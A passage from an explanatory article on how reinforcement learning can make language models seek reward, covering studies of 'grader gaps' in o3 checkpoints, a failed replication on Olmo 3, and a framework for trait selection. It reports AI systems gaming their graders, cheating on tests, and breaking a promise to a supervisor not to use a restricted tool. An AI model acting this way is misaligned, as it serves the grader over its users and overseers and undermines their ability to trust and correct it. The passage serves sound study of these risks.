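| Granting only | 1.386 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Length only | 0 | 1.386 | 80% | 20% |
| Both equally | 0.693 | 0.693 | 80% | 50% |

One reward model could lead to an assistant that grants every refund in a single line, and another to an assistant that explains the returns policy at length. Sharma and colleagues had a mild version of this problem. Replies that matched the user's stated views often also matched implied ones, so they reported the combined effect instead of relying on separate estimates.

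It is easy to draw the wrong lesson from the sustainability result in Community Alignment. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing, so hostility to environmentalism seems unlikely to explain it. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The ratings therefore fit both the rule "stay relevant" and the rule "avoid mentioning sustainability". A model that learned the second rule would do well on these requests but badly on a question about recycling.

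Developers can rule out some of the wrong goals by collecting comparisons in which the features do not occur together, such as short refund promises against long refusals. This works only for goals that somebody has thought of. It cannot rule out the goal of producing whatever earns a high score, because that goal agrees with the reward in every possible training example.

### Models that follow the grader

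Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested for this goal in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model, a test or a monitor. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

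Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first set, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact style of Python code, while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. The second set reversed these preferences. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy wrote comprehensions than the second. If the first did so 70 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

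A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), explains why the documents describe two authorities that disagree. If they mentioned only the grader, a model might write more comprehensions because the documents discussed them so often, or because it inferred that users wanted them too.

The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more, on average, across 14 coding evaluations. Gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model hadn't simply become more obedient.

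In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't complete the task without it. An early version of o3 broke its promise 40 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completing the task, and a late version did so 87 per cent of the time. When they read instead that the grader rewarded honesty, the rate fell from 24 per cent in the early version to 9 per cent in the late one. An observer who saw only this second result might have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

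The method also gave sensible results on models whose goals were better known. When the researchers trained models to please one authority, the largest gap on short Python tasks always favoured that authority. An open model trained by other researchers to cheat on its tests had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. However, the size of the trend in o3 varied between evaluations, and both sets of invented documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps simply by drawing attention to honesty.

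The effect may not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't overturn the original result, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models follow the grader.

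### Which traits spread during training

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues proposed a mathematical framework for such questions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces "trait selection decomposition", which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to compare and test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about these changes. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training should favour reward-seeking, and hypothesises that more varied training makes it more likely. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training tasks are varied enough.

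A rough calculation shows why the variety of training tasks could matter. Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps, and each step in which a strategy earns a reward multiplies its odds of being used by 1.01. If there are ten kinds of task, a strategy that works on only one of them earns a reward in about 100 steps, which multiplies its odds by 2.7. If there are 100 kinds, it earns a reward in about ten steps, and its odds grow by only a tenth. A strategy that works on every task earns a reward in all 1,000 steps, however many kinds there are. That multiplies its odds by about 21,000, enough to take it from one reply in 10,000 to about two in three.

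The framework and the o3 experiments concern reinforcement learning in general, including training where a program checks the answers. The argument about variety could also apply to human ratings if raters' tastes are similar across all kinds of request. For example, telling customers what they want to hear could earn the shop's assistant a higher score on almost anything they ask, while knowing the returns policy helps only with questions about returns.
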